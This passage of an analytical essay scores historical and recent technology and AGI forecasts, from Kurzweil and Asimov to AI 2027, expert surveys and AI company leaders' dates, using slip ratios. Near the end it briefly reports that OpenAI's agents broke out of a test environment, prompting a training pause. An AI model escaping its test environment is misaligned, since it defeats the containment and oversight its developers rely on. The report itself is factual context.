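The misses include both late forecasts and apparent dead ends. In 1949 Clarke predicted robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. The first rover to drive on Mars arrived in 1997 and several have followed, so he was roughly right about the machines but too early about the date and too high about their number. In 1960 he imagined factories that used fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century. None exists. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 ground travel would increasingly take place a foot or two above the ground, but cars still ran on wheels in 2014.

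### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts are better for testing lateness because he attached dates to them. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the worlds of 2009 and 2019 in detail, so it provides ten-year and twenty-year forecasts made by the same author at the same time.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, organised volunteers to score both sets. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements. Nine volunteers each rated as many as they liked, in random order, on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 percent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through another website, rated 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

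Thirty-four volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019. Karnofsky reports that 52 percent of the ratings were plain "false", and that false and weakly false ratings outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one.

Kurzweil has claimed a far better record. By his count, 86 percent of his 147 predictions were right: 115 were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Credit for lateness explains little of the gap between his figure and the volunteers' scores, since it would still be 78 percent without those 12. Luu checked the dated forecasts on Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and found that 4 of the 59 that could be rated had come true.

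| Scorer | Forecasts scored | Right, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 of his own choosing | 86% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 for 2009, picked at random | 50% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | 172 for 2009 | 30% |
| Thirty-four volunteers | 105 for 2019 | about 25% |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% |

*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told its volunteers to take dates seriously. They were to grade a forecast of a major pandemic "in 2018" as false or weakly false, but one "around 2018" as true or weakly true. They also had to ignore the effects of Covid-19, which made some of Kurzweil's claims about remote teaching look much better in 2020 than in 2019.

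Several forecasts scored as misses have since come closer to being true. Kurzweil expected computers to produce art and music in every field by 2019. Luu marked that as wrong in 2022, just as image generators were becoming popular, and AI systems now make pictures, songs and films. Kurzweil also expected answering machines in the early 2000s to ask callers what they wanted and judge how urgent it was. Google put such a feature on its phones in 2018, and Apple followed in 2025. A 2020 commenter on Armstrong's results also pointed to translation apps that people can use in ordinary conversation, and noted that Kurzweil's forecasts about software held up much better than those about hardware and biology.

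Ray Kurzweil expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be the main material for computing by 2019, but they have not replaced silicon. In 2001 he also expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved that date to 2029, so the predicted wait had grown from 10 years to 13.

A popular defence of Kurzweil is that he is right but early. If he is always ten years early, most of his forecasts for 2019 should be true in 2029, or in 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. If most are still false in 2039, he was wrong about the direction of technology.

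### "Fine" or poor

Karnofsky and Luu reached opposite verdicts from much of the same evidence. Karnofsky calls the science fiction writers' record "fine" overall and places Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu worked from a Wikipedia list of futurists and found that every one he could score did badly. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent of his predictions right in the half of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon did best, with 10 percent.

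They disagree about what counts as a prediction, how close it has to come to count as correct, and how good a record has to be. They hardly disagree about what happened. Neither thinks that people wore computer displays in their glasses in 2009 or that life expectancy had passed 100 by 2019.

Luu objects that Karnofsky leaves near misses out of the hit rate instead of counting them as misses. Counting every ambiguous case as a miss, which is stricter than Luu asks for, lowers Asimov's hit rate only from 44 to 35 percent and Clarke's from 47 to 40. Luu accepts that the three writers would still beat the futurists on his own list.

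Luu's complaint about vague predictions is more serious. Arb scored one passage by Asimov as unambiguously right although it only asks questions, such as whether computers might make professional sport too predictable to enjoy. In another, Asimov writes that computers "may well" foster human creativity, which no outcome could contradict. Arb concedes in its report that almost none of the predictions say that a given technology will reach a given level by a given year. Luu is right to want such predictions dropped, because they add successes that could not have been failures.

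Luu and Armstrong also split compound forecasts differently. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this wrong because only the last was true. Counting each size as a separate forecast would give one success out of four. Armstrong broke the text into short statements, which gives a partly correct prediction more chances to be counted as right.

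Luu's sharpest criticism concerns the 2019 ratings. Karnofsky's figures come from adding up all the volunteers' votes, of which 12 percent were "true". Luu instead averages the votes for each statement, and only 3 of the 105 averages round to "true". He is right that a share of votes is not a share of forecasts, especially when volunteers could skip statements. But averaging pulls scores towards the middle, so it also reduces the share rated "false". Only 32 of the 105 averages, or 30 percent, round to "false", compared with 52 percent of the votes. By Luu's method, most of Kurzweil's forecasts were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

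In his reply to Kurzweil's defenders, Luu agrees that someone whose bold predictions all came true ten years late would be worth listening to, even if they lost every bet. But he finds that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly dull, such as the forecast that the world economy would not collapse. A forecaster who makes 40 safe predictions and 22 wild ones, and gets 7 of the safe ones right, deserves no extra credit for boldness.

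Arb's difficulty ratings allow the same check on the science fiction writers. On their difficult predictions, Asimov was right 48 percent of the time and Clarke 58 percent, slightly better than their overall rates. Heinlein got 1 out of 17 right. Luu's objection therefore applies to Heinlein but not to the other two, provided that difficulty ratings made with hindsight can be trusted.

Karnofsky admits that he has no numerical benchmark for a good forecasting record. Luu uses the record of the programmer Steve Yegge, who made nine predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scores them at 4.5 out of 9 as written, but at 7 or 8 out of 9 if Yegge gets credit for being right about direction. That credit raises the best record on Luu's list of technology forecasts with dates from 50 percent to at least 78 percent. Luu did not give the futurists the same credit,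 so his figures of 3 to 10 percent for them measure direction and timing together and can't show how often they were wrong about direction.

### Why old lists teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old forecasting exercises that could show how far to trust long-range predictions. He found several scored collections and paid for a new one, but concluded that it is hard to learn much from any of them.

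Vague wording is the most common obstacle to scoring old forecasts. A 1964 forecast said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another forecast from the same year predicted "high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it could only pass IQ tests, or only play chess.

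Forecasts with numbers are much easier to score. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level around 2005, so the slip was five years and the slip ratio was 1.2, which can be calculated without a panel. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check, though. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the scorers' two sources disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

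Most old forecasts also have no stated probability and no baseline to compare them with. A hit rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were, since anyone can score well by predicting that the world's population will stay above five billion. Karnofsky mentions two other studies with overall accuracy rates of 76 and 37 percent. The forecasters in the first may just have answered easier questions, and we can't tell without a simple rival forecast on the same questions, such as a poll from the time or an extended trend line.

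Muehlhauser also doubts that past forecasters had much reason to be accurate, because even the most prominent exercises seem to have had no plan for checking the results. When one method does beat another, the studies can rarely show why. People who forecast now may also use different methods on different kinds of question, so an old hit rate may not apply to them. This problem is greater for AI company leaders, who are building what they predict, because few of the people on these lists were doing so. Kurzweil was an exception. Luu notes that he founded a company in 1982 to build the voice-activated typewriter he predicted for 1985.

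### A list scored twice

A better test would use a complete list of forecasts, fixed in advance, with one claim, one date and one probability for each item. Sceptics would give their own probabilities for the same items. Scorers would check each item at its deadline, and check anything still missing again when its slip ratio reached 2. They would report the shares of items that were on time, late, still pending and abandoned.

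The most useful result would be the share of missed forecasts that later came true. Suppose a list like Kahn and Wiener's has 55 misses at the deadline. If 40 of them arrive by the second scoring, a missed date is only weak evidence that the technology isn't coming, and someone whose AGI date passes without AGI may well have been wrong only about the timing. If only 5 arrive, a missed date usually means the forecast was wrong about more than the timing, and the famous late arrivals are rare exceptions.

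Some long-running lists come close. Brooks has promised to track his 2018 predictions for 32 years and is about a quarter of the way through. But they are one man's predictions, and the dates he named are further apart from now on. Tetlock's study of expert judgment included questions with horizons of up to 25 years, and Muehlhauser expected the last of them to come due by 2026. Those questions were precise and had fixed answers, but they concerned matters such as elections and defence spending, not inventions.

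Scoring old lists again now also takes less work. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI's o1 model extract and score the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. The trial was small, and the model is now old. Arb also spent five of its eight weeks finding the texts, but *The Year 2000* needs no such search because all 100 forecasts are on five pages. Their slip ratio reaches 2 in 2033.

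## Do recent AI forecasts still run late?

Kahn and Wiener wrote their list in 1967, and Kurzweil's book came out in 1999. Forecasts this old justify moving AGI dates later only if AI forecasters still expect advances too soon. Since 2016, several groups have made AI forecasts precise enough to score, and many of the predicted dates have now passed.

### Grading a scenario as it unfolds

It is too early to tell how late today's AGI forecasts are, but if a forecast includes intermediate steps, readers can check whether events are keeping up with it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario in which a company automates its programming by about the start of 2027 and builds a superintelligence by the end of that year. It includes figures for test scores, revenue and computing power that readers can compare with actual results.

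The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method with four steps: write a detailed trajectory, wait, measure how fast events are moving compared with the trajectory, and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. The relative speed is the pace multiplier. For a single milestone it is:

pace multiplier = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it actually took

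In the scenario, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, so progress on this measure was about one third as fast as predicted. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. In August it raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. The scenario allowed about 21 months from publication to automated programming. At 75 percent of that pace, it would take 28 months (21 ÷ 0.75), which fits the group's estimate of mid-2027. At 60 percent, the date would be early 2028.

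If the pace stays constant, the slip ratio is 1 divided by the pace multiplier. A pace of 75 percent gives a slip ratio of 1.3, and 65 percent gives 1.5. *AI 2027* has therefore been running late by about as much as the psychology students' theses, and by much less than the chess forecast.

### What the multiplier depends on

On one of the most important measures, progress was either well behind the forecast or about on pace, depending on which curve the graders use as the forecast. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. The forecasters published a graph of how this "time horizon" would grow, but the graph contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on that graph and 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of their forecasting model.

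The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. The 65 percent figure comes from grouping them into categories and weighting the categories equally, which produced results between 58 and 66 percent. Weighting all 15 predictions equally produced a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The AI Futures Project prefers categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than what the models can do. This choice is reasonable, but it changes the result by roughly as much as the revision between February and August did.

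That revision may not reflect faster progress either, because in August the group dropped some older predictions, including its test-score predictions for mid-2025. One of those was the scenario's forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent. It reached only 74.5 percent.

The forecasters had also overestimated their starting point. After a METR trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, they lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up work on AI software in early 2025. Their estimate for late 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025. The AI Futures Project says the grade is arguably too harsh, because AI's contribution did grow during the year.

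Some predictions don't fit a multiplier. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring computing power a national priority. The group had seen no sign of this by August. Applying a multiplier would treat the event as late, but it may never happen.

The biggest problem is that 100 percent means the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario, which was faster than its authors' median forecasts. A note added in November 2025 says that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were later. In April 2025 Eli Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than automated coding, was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the scenario. A date of mid-2030 implies little more than a third of the scenario's pace, so 75 percent is much faster than Lifland expected. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was only about a year later than the scenario,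 which implies a pace of roughly 70 percent, so events have gone about as he expected.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The same forecasters have repeatedly changed their AGI dates. The table gives their median dates for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first five rows come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the last comes from applying the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

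| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 in January 2025, and over the next twelve months it moved about three and a half years later. He had become convinced of large gaps between doing well on tests and doing the real work. Lifland moved his date after correcting errors in the group's model and seeing METR's trial. Then in early 2026 coding agents improved faster than either had expected. They cut their estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also decided that automated coding would require a time horizon of one year rather than three.

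If these forecasters' dates were reliably too early, they should mostly have had to move them later, as the speech researchers did between 1997 and 2009. Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved theirs in both directions, and Lifland's is still decades earlier than it was in 2021. His 2021 date was 2060, which already included a correction for optimism because he assumed that people drawn to AI and AI safety lean towards early dates. By January 2024 he had moved it to 2038. AGI has not arrived, so his newer forecasts could still prove less accurate than his first, but nothing that happened in those years persuaded him to make the correction larger.

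The largest change came in November 2026. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed. The part due to AI is therefore:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7 times the earlier rate

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent even in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.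 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

As recently as August, the scenario's prediction about AI's contribution to AI research was one of its worst-graded. Anyone who had slowed that part of the forecast to match its grade would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

The new estimate is also uncertain. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives METR's 95 percent interval for the overall speed-up as 1.5 to 2.8. It adds that other assumptions about how hard the test questions were produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the speed-up due to AI would be only 8 percent by the same calculation. METR also removed from the public version its evidence that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

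Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes several other people who reconsidered their dates after reading METR's report, and many sceptics. The revisions to earlier dates should not count as independent evidence, since they were reactions to the same estimate.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A scenario by one small group could be unusually good or bad. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked a larger group to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It got 421 responses, mostly from people who followed it on social media or read its newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were the kind of enthusiasts whose dates should be too early if the case for delay is right.

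The table gives their median forecasts as reported by the research group Epoch AI. The last column divides the actual change by the predicted change, so a figure above 1 means progress was faster than forecast.

| Measure | Start | Forecast | Actual | Actual ÷ predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
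| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.2 |

Only one of the five test scores was clearly below the forecast, and two were well above it. The most striking error was in the revenue forecast, partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure. The companies' combined revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling from the right figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

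The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Some people answered before OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24 percent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this score already exceeded their median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement overreacted and guessed about ten points too high. The combined median fell between the two groups' forecasts.

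Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the actual result. The result fell within 87 percent of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70 percent for Cybench, and only 58 percent for revenue. A typical respondent therefore had little reason to widen their ranges for test scores, but good reason to widen their range for revenue, especially upwards.

The public paid much less attention to AI than the respondents expected. The respondents' errors went in both directions, so neither "too optimistic" nor "too pessimistic" describes them well.

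### Experts surveyed in 2016 and 2022

One year is a short test, and those respondents were enthusiasts. A longer test began in 2016, when the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 published AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Alexander checked the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later, including some that had still not been reached. The researchers had expected AI to write a passable high school history essay in 2023, which he scored as exactly right. They had also expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021, but no machine could.

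Grace repeated the survey in 2022, and this time Alexander counted nine milestones that came early and none that came late. No milestone could have been late yet, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median date in the 2022 answers was 2024. The count is therefore weak evidence of a dramatic swing towards pessimism. As with Taggart and colleagues' simulated products, scoring only the events that have happened favors people who expect short waits.

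This objection doesn't apply to all of the evidence. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The researchers had given eight of the nine early milestones less than a 10 percent chance of arriving that soon. They had also dated three of the nine to 2025 or later, although AI had reached them by 2021, so some respondents were not following the research.

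Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable and give the same number whenever they are asked. The two surveys were six years apart, so repeating the same number would have moved the predicted date six years later. The typical date moved three years, halfway between that and no change. Forecasts made this way come true late when progress is slow, as it was in speech recognition, and early when progress speeds up.

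Recent surveys may have set their dates for AI in mathematics far too late. The median date for AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. If the Erdős result of May 2026 counts, the slip ratios are 0.2 and about 0.3. The proof came 40 years before the 2016 survey's date, but 59 years after the date Simon and Newell had named for an important new theorem.

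A survey in December 2024 missed by even more. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Either result would mean that AI reached the milestone less than two years after the survey, rather than almost thirty.

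### Forecasters who compete for prizes

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined a Metaculus contest that offered prize money for accurate predictions, which gave forecasters an incentive to be careful that survey respondents lack. Of the contest's 111 questions about AI progress, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto tested whether the results fell above or below the forecasts more often than chance would explain, and found no overall bias.

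However, the direction of the errors varied by type of question. Forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error. Some of the overestimates are weak evidence about AI, such as those for the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

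The forecasts were unbiased but not especially accurate. About 70 percent of the final predictions beat a forecast that treated every possible answer as equally likely, but the average score was far below the site's usual standard. Multiplying all the forecasts by the same correction would not have helped, because the errors did not lean in one direction.

Later forecasts more consistently underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd compared about 18 months of results with predictions by superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions), AI experts and the public, and found that nearly all the predictions were too slow. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be slightly too fast. Most forecasters expected AI's time horizon at 80 percent success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a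 combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was $100 billion by July.

Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The score had reached 94 percent by September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible way to forecast, but the forecasts will be too slow if the faster trend continues.

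### From test scores to AGI

The recent record gives little support for moving every AI date later. Forecasts of test scores have mostly been about right or underestimated progress, and since 2024 the large errors have mainly been underestimates. *AI 2027* is the main exception, and even its pace implies a slip ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.5. Doubling the time in a recent test-score forecast because speech recognition or chess took so long would usually have made the forecast less accurate.

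Progress toward AGI may not follow test scores, though. Tests have fixed questions and agreed marking, and companies can train models to do well on them. Epoch AI notes that even RE-Bench, which is meant to resemble AI research, uses neat problems with quick feedback, while real research involves enormous codebases and many tasks at once. The skills that are hardest to test may be the last to arrive, and we can't work out how long they will take from forecasts of next year's scores.

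The AI Digest survey provides direct evidence of this limit. People who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted scores on the AI research tests about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. So we can't use accuracy on the 2025 scores to decide whose AGI date to trust. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a researcher who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree largely about how much test scores mean.

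The recent forecasts also cover shorter periods than the AGI forecasts they would have to support. Most of the successful ones looked only a year or two ahead, and progress that stays on schedule for two years can still stall in the fifth. The forecasts also overlap heavily, because a single improvement in training methods can raise several benchmark scores at once.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 will be a better test, because the capability is much closer to AGI and the lead time is only about 14 months. If nobody deliberately slows development and the capability is still missing in early 2029, the forecast's slip ratio will have reached 2. Outsiders may struggle to score it, however, because whether it has come true depends on which researchers a company would choose to keep, and no company is likely to test that.

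## Applying the three corrections to AI company leaders' AGI dates

Nearly all the AGI dates that AI company leaders give are before 2030. The table gives the latest date from each of six leaders, converted to a calendar year where the leader gave a length of time instead. Shane Legg is a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

| Leader | What is supposed to arrive | Latest date | Earlier dates |
|---|---|---|---|
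| Sam Altman, OpenAI | An automated AI researcher (a company goal) | March 2028 | September 2024: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | "Decent chance" by early 2027 to early 2028 | October 2024: as early as 2026. January 2025: early 2027 to early 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Every human cognitive ability | Late 2028 to late 2029 | April 2026: very likely by spring 2031. June 2026: mid-2029 to mid-2031 |
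| Elon Musk, xAI | Superhuman ability at anything digital | End of 2027 | April 2024: smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | AGI, with users left to judge | Already here, in his personal view | None |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | The cognitive tasks people can typically do | Even chance by 2028 | The same since about 2011 |

Hassabis has moved his AGI date the most this year. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October that it was two to three years away. Between June and October, the middle of his range moved from mid-2030 to spring 2029. Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that other outlets give different figures for his earlier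 forecasts, so the exact sequence is disputed.

Kanchwala cites a report that Amodei, at Davos in January 2025, spoke of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. A year later, Amodei saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years. Both windows run from January 2027 to January 2028, so his date has not slipped, but it has not been tested yet.

Altman's position is the hardest to determine. Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026) reports that he told *Forbes* "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", then said a few days later that he had meant this spiritually and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs. OpenAI's goal, stated in September 2026, is easier to use: an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system might still fall short of AGI by Hassabis's definition.

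Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has already reached AGI, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, so he doesn't need to forecast a date. An earlier agreement with Microsoft attached contractual consequences to AGI, but Brockman told reporters that this no longer applied and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. If a leader can announce AGI without facing consequences or meeting a fixed test, the announcement is poor evidence that an earlier forecast came true.

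### Amodei's forecast about code

Most AGI dates are still untested, but leaders also make short-term forecasts that can be scored now. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline was September 2025 at the latest.

In October 2025 Amodei said the 90 percent figure was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. That would be seven months after the forecast, a slip ratio of 1.2 if he is allowed the full six months. But in January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson gave *Fortune* a company-wide range of 70 to 90 percent, which suggests Amodei had spoken too soon or meant only particular teams. The best evidence is a securities filing from October 2026, in which Anthropic reported that its model Claude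 wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

The filing does not give the month when the share first passed 90 percent. If that happened between January and September 2026, the wait was 10 to 18 months and the slip ratio is between 1.7 and 3.

All of these figures are for Anthropic, but Amodei did not limit his forecast to Anthropic. He spoke of "the code", to an audience interested in jobs across the economy. Nobody measures the share for all the world's software, but Google, which has far more programmers than Anthropic and builds its own AI models, put its share at about half in early 2026. On the natural reading, the forecast failed at its deadline. If it is still pending in December 2026, its ratio is at least 3.5.

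AI can also write 90 percent of the code without doing 90 percent of what programmers used to do. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who still typed as much code by hand as in 2024 would therefore have typed only about 2 percent of that output.

### Two more short forecasts

In August 2025 Musk said xAI would release its model Grok 5 before the end of the year. xAI had not released it by early December 2026, so the wait was at least 3.3 times as long as he predicted. He was forecasting his own company's product less than five months ahead, so he had an insider's advantages.

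OpenAI did better with a goal that Altman announced in October 2025, to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. In September 2026 the company said it had met the goal, which gives a slip ratio of 1, though OpenAI both set the criteria and judged the result.

| Forecast | Made | Date named | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of code, at Anthropic | March 2025 | September 2025 | 1.7 to 3 |
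| 90% of code, everywhere | March 2025 | September 2025 | at least 3.5 if still pending |
| Release of Grok 5 | August 2025 | End of 2025 | at least 3.3 |
| Automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | 1.0 by OpenAI's own judgment |

This table is a poor basis for a multiplier. People remember Amodei's and Musk's forecasts because they came true late, and a delay of a few months produces a large ratio when the lead time is short. Todd's wider comparison, in which company heads predicted progress only slightly too fast, is better evidence of their usual error.

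### Musk's missed dates

At least the Anthropic version of Amodei's forecast came true. Musk's AGI forecasts may come true late or not at all, and nobody can tell yet which.

*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares two of Musk's forecasts. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level "by the end of next year". The date moved 24 months, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, in the 28 months between the two statements. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, calls this the same prediction with the date quietly pushed back.

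That is a little unfair, because the second forecast requires superhuman skill at every digital task, which makes it harder to meet, but no physical skill, which makes it easier. Marcus also counts few, if any, of the ten challenges he set for AI in 2024 as solved. One of them was turning written mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check, which AI systems were doing for research-level proofs by late 2026.

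The 2024 forecast's slip ratio is 1.4 if Brockman is right about Astra. If the forecast is still pending, the ratio is at least 1.5, and it will be 2.1 if AI reaches the forecast level at the end of 2027.

Musk has given other dates. Ingham (2026) reports in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* that his outer limit in July 2026 was 2031. When asked in September how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he said that AGI would be Grok 5, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). A year earlier, he had put the chance of Grok 5 being AGI at 10 percent. As with his self-driving forecasts, the score depends on which statement the scorer picks.

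A missed date is also some evidence against a forecast's direction, but only to the extent that people believed the date. Suppose someone thought in 2024 that AGI had a 90 percent chance of ever arriving and, if it did, an even chance of arriving by the end of 2025. That person gave 45 percent to arrival by then, 45 percent to later arrival and 10 percent to "never". When 2025 ended without AGI, only the last two possibilities remained, so the chance that AGI would ever arrive fell to 45 ÷ 55, or 82 percent. With a one-in-ten chance of arrival by that date instead of an even one, it would have fallen only to 89 percent. Most observers never took Musk's date seriously, so his miss should barely affect their belief that AGI will ever arrive.

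### What the leaders know and what they stand to gain

Corrections based on chess or speech recognition forecasts apply to these leaders only if they resemble the older forecasters. Simon, Newell and Gates were also closely involved with the technology they forecast, and their dates were still too early.

Today's leaders may have a better view of the next step, since they use models that the public has not seen. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026) is an August magazine report from two weeks at the company. According to 凤凰网's summary, OpenAI demonstrated 16 agents working together on research-level mathematics, and automated research that could complete a junior AI researcher's week of work. Astra, the model behind these demonstrations, reached its first users in September. More recently, Altman said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the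 universe (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this claim until the models come out.

This head start helps with forecasts of a few months, but much less with the two or three years that Hassabis has in mind. If he can see half a year further ahead than the public, that covers about a fifth of the wait.

Leaders can also affect when AGI arrives. OpenAI paused the training of stronger models after its agents broke out of a test environment in July, 凤凰网 reports, and it held Astra back for more safety testing. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. If OpenAI misses March 2028 because it chose to slow down, the miss will not show that its leaders misjudged the difficulty. Old slip ratios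 include little delay of this kind. Lifland and colleagues forecast what happens if nobody deliberately slows development, but company leaders rarely attach that condition to their dates, so they can blame any delay on caution afterwards.

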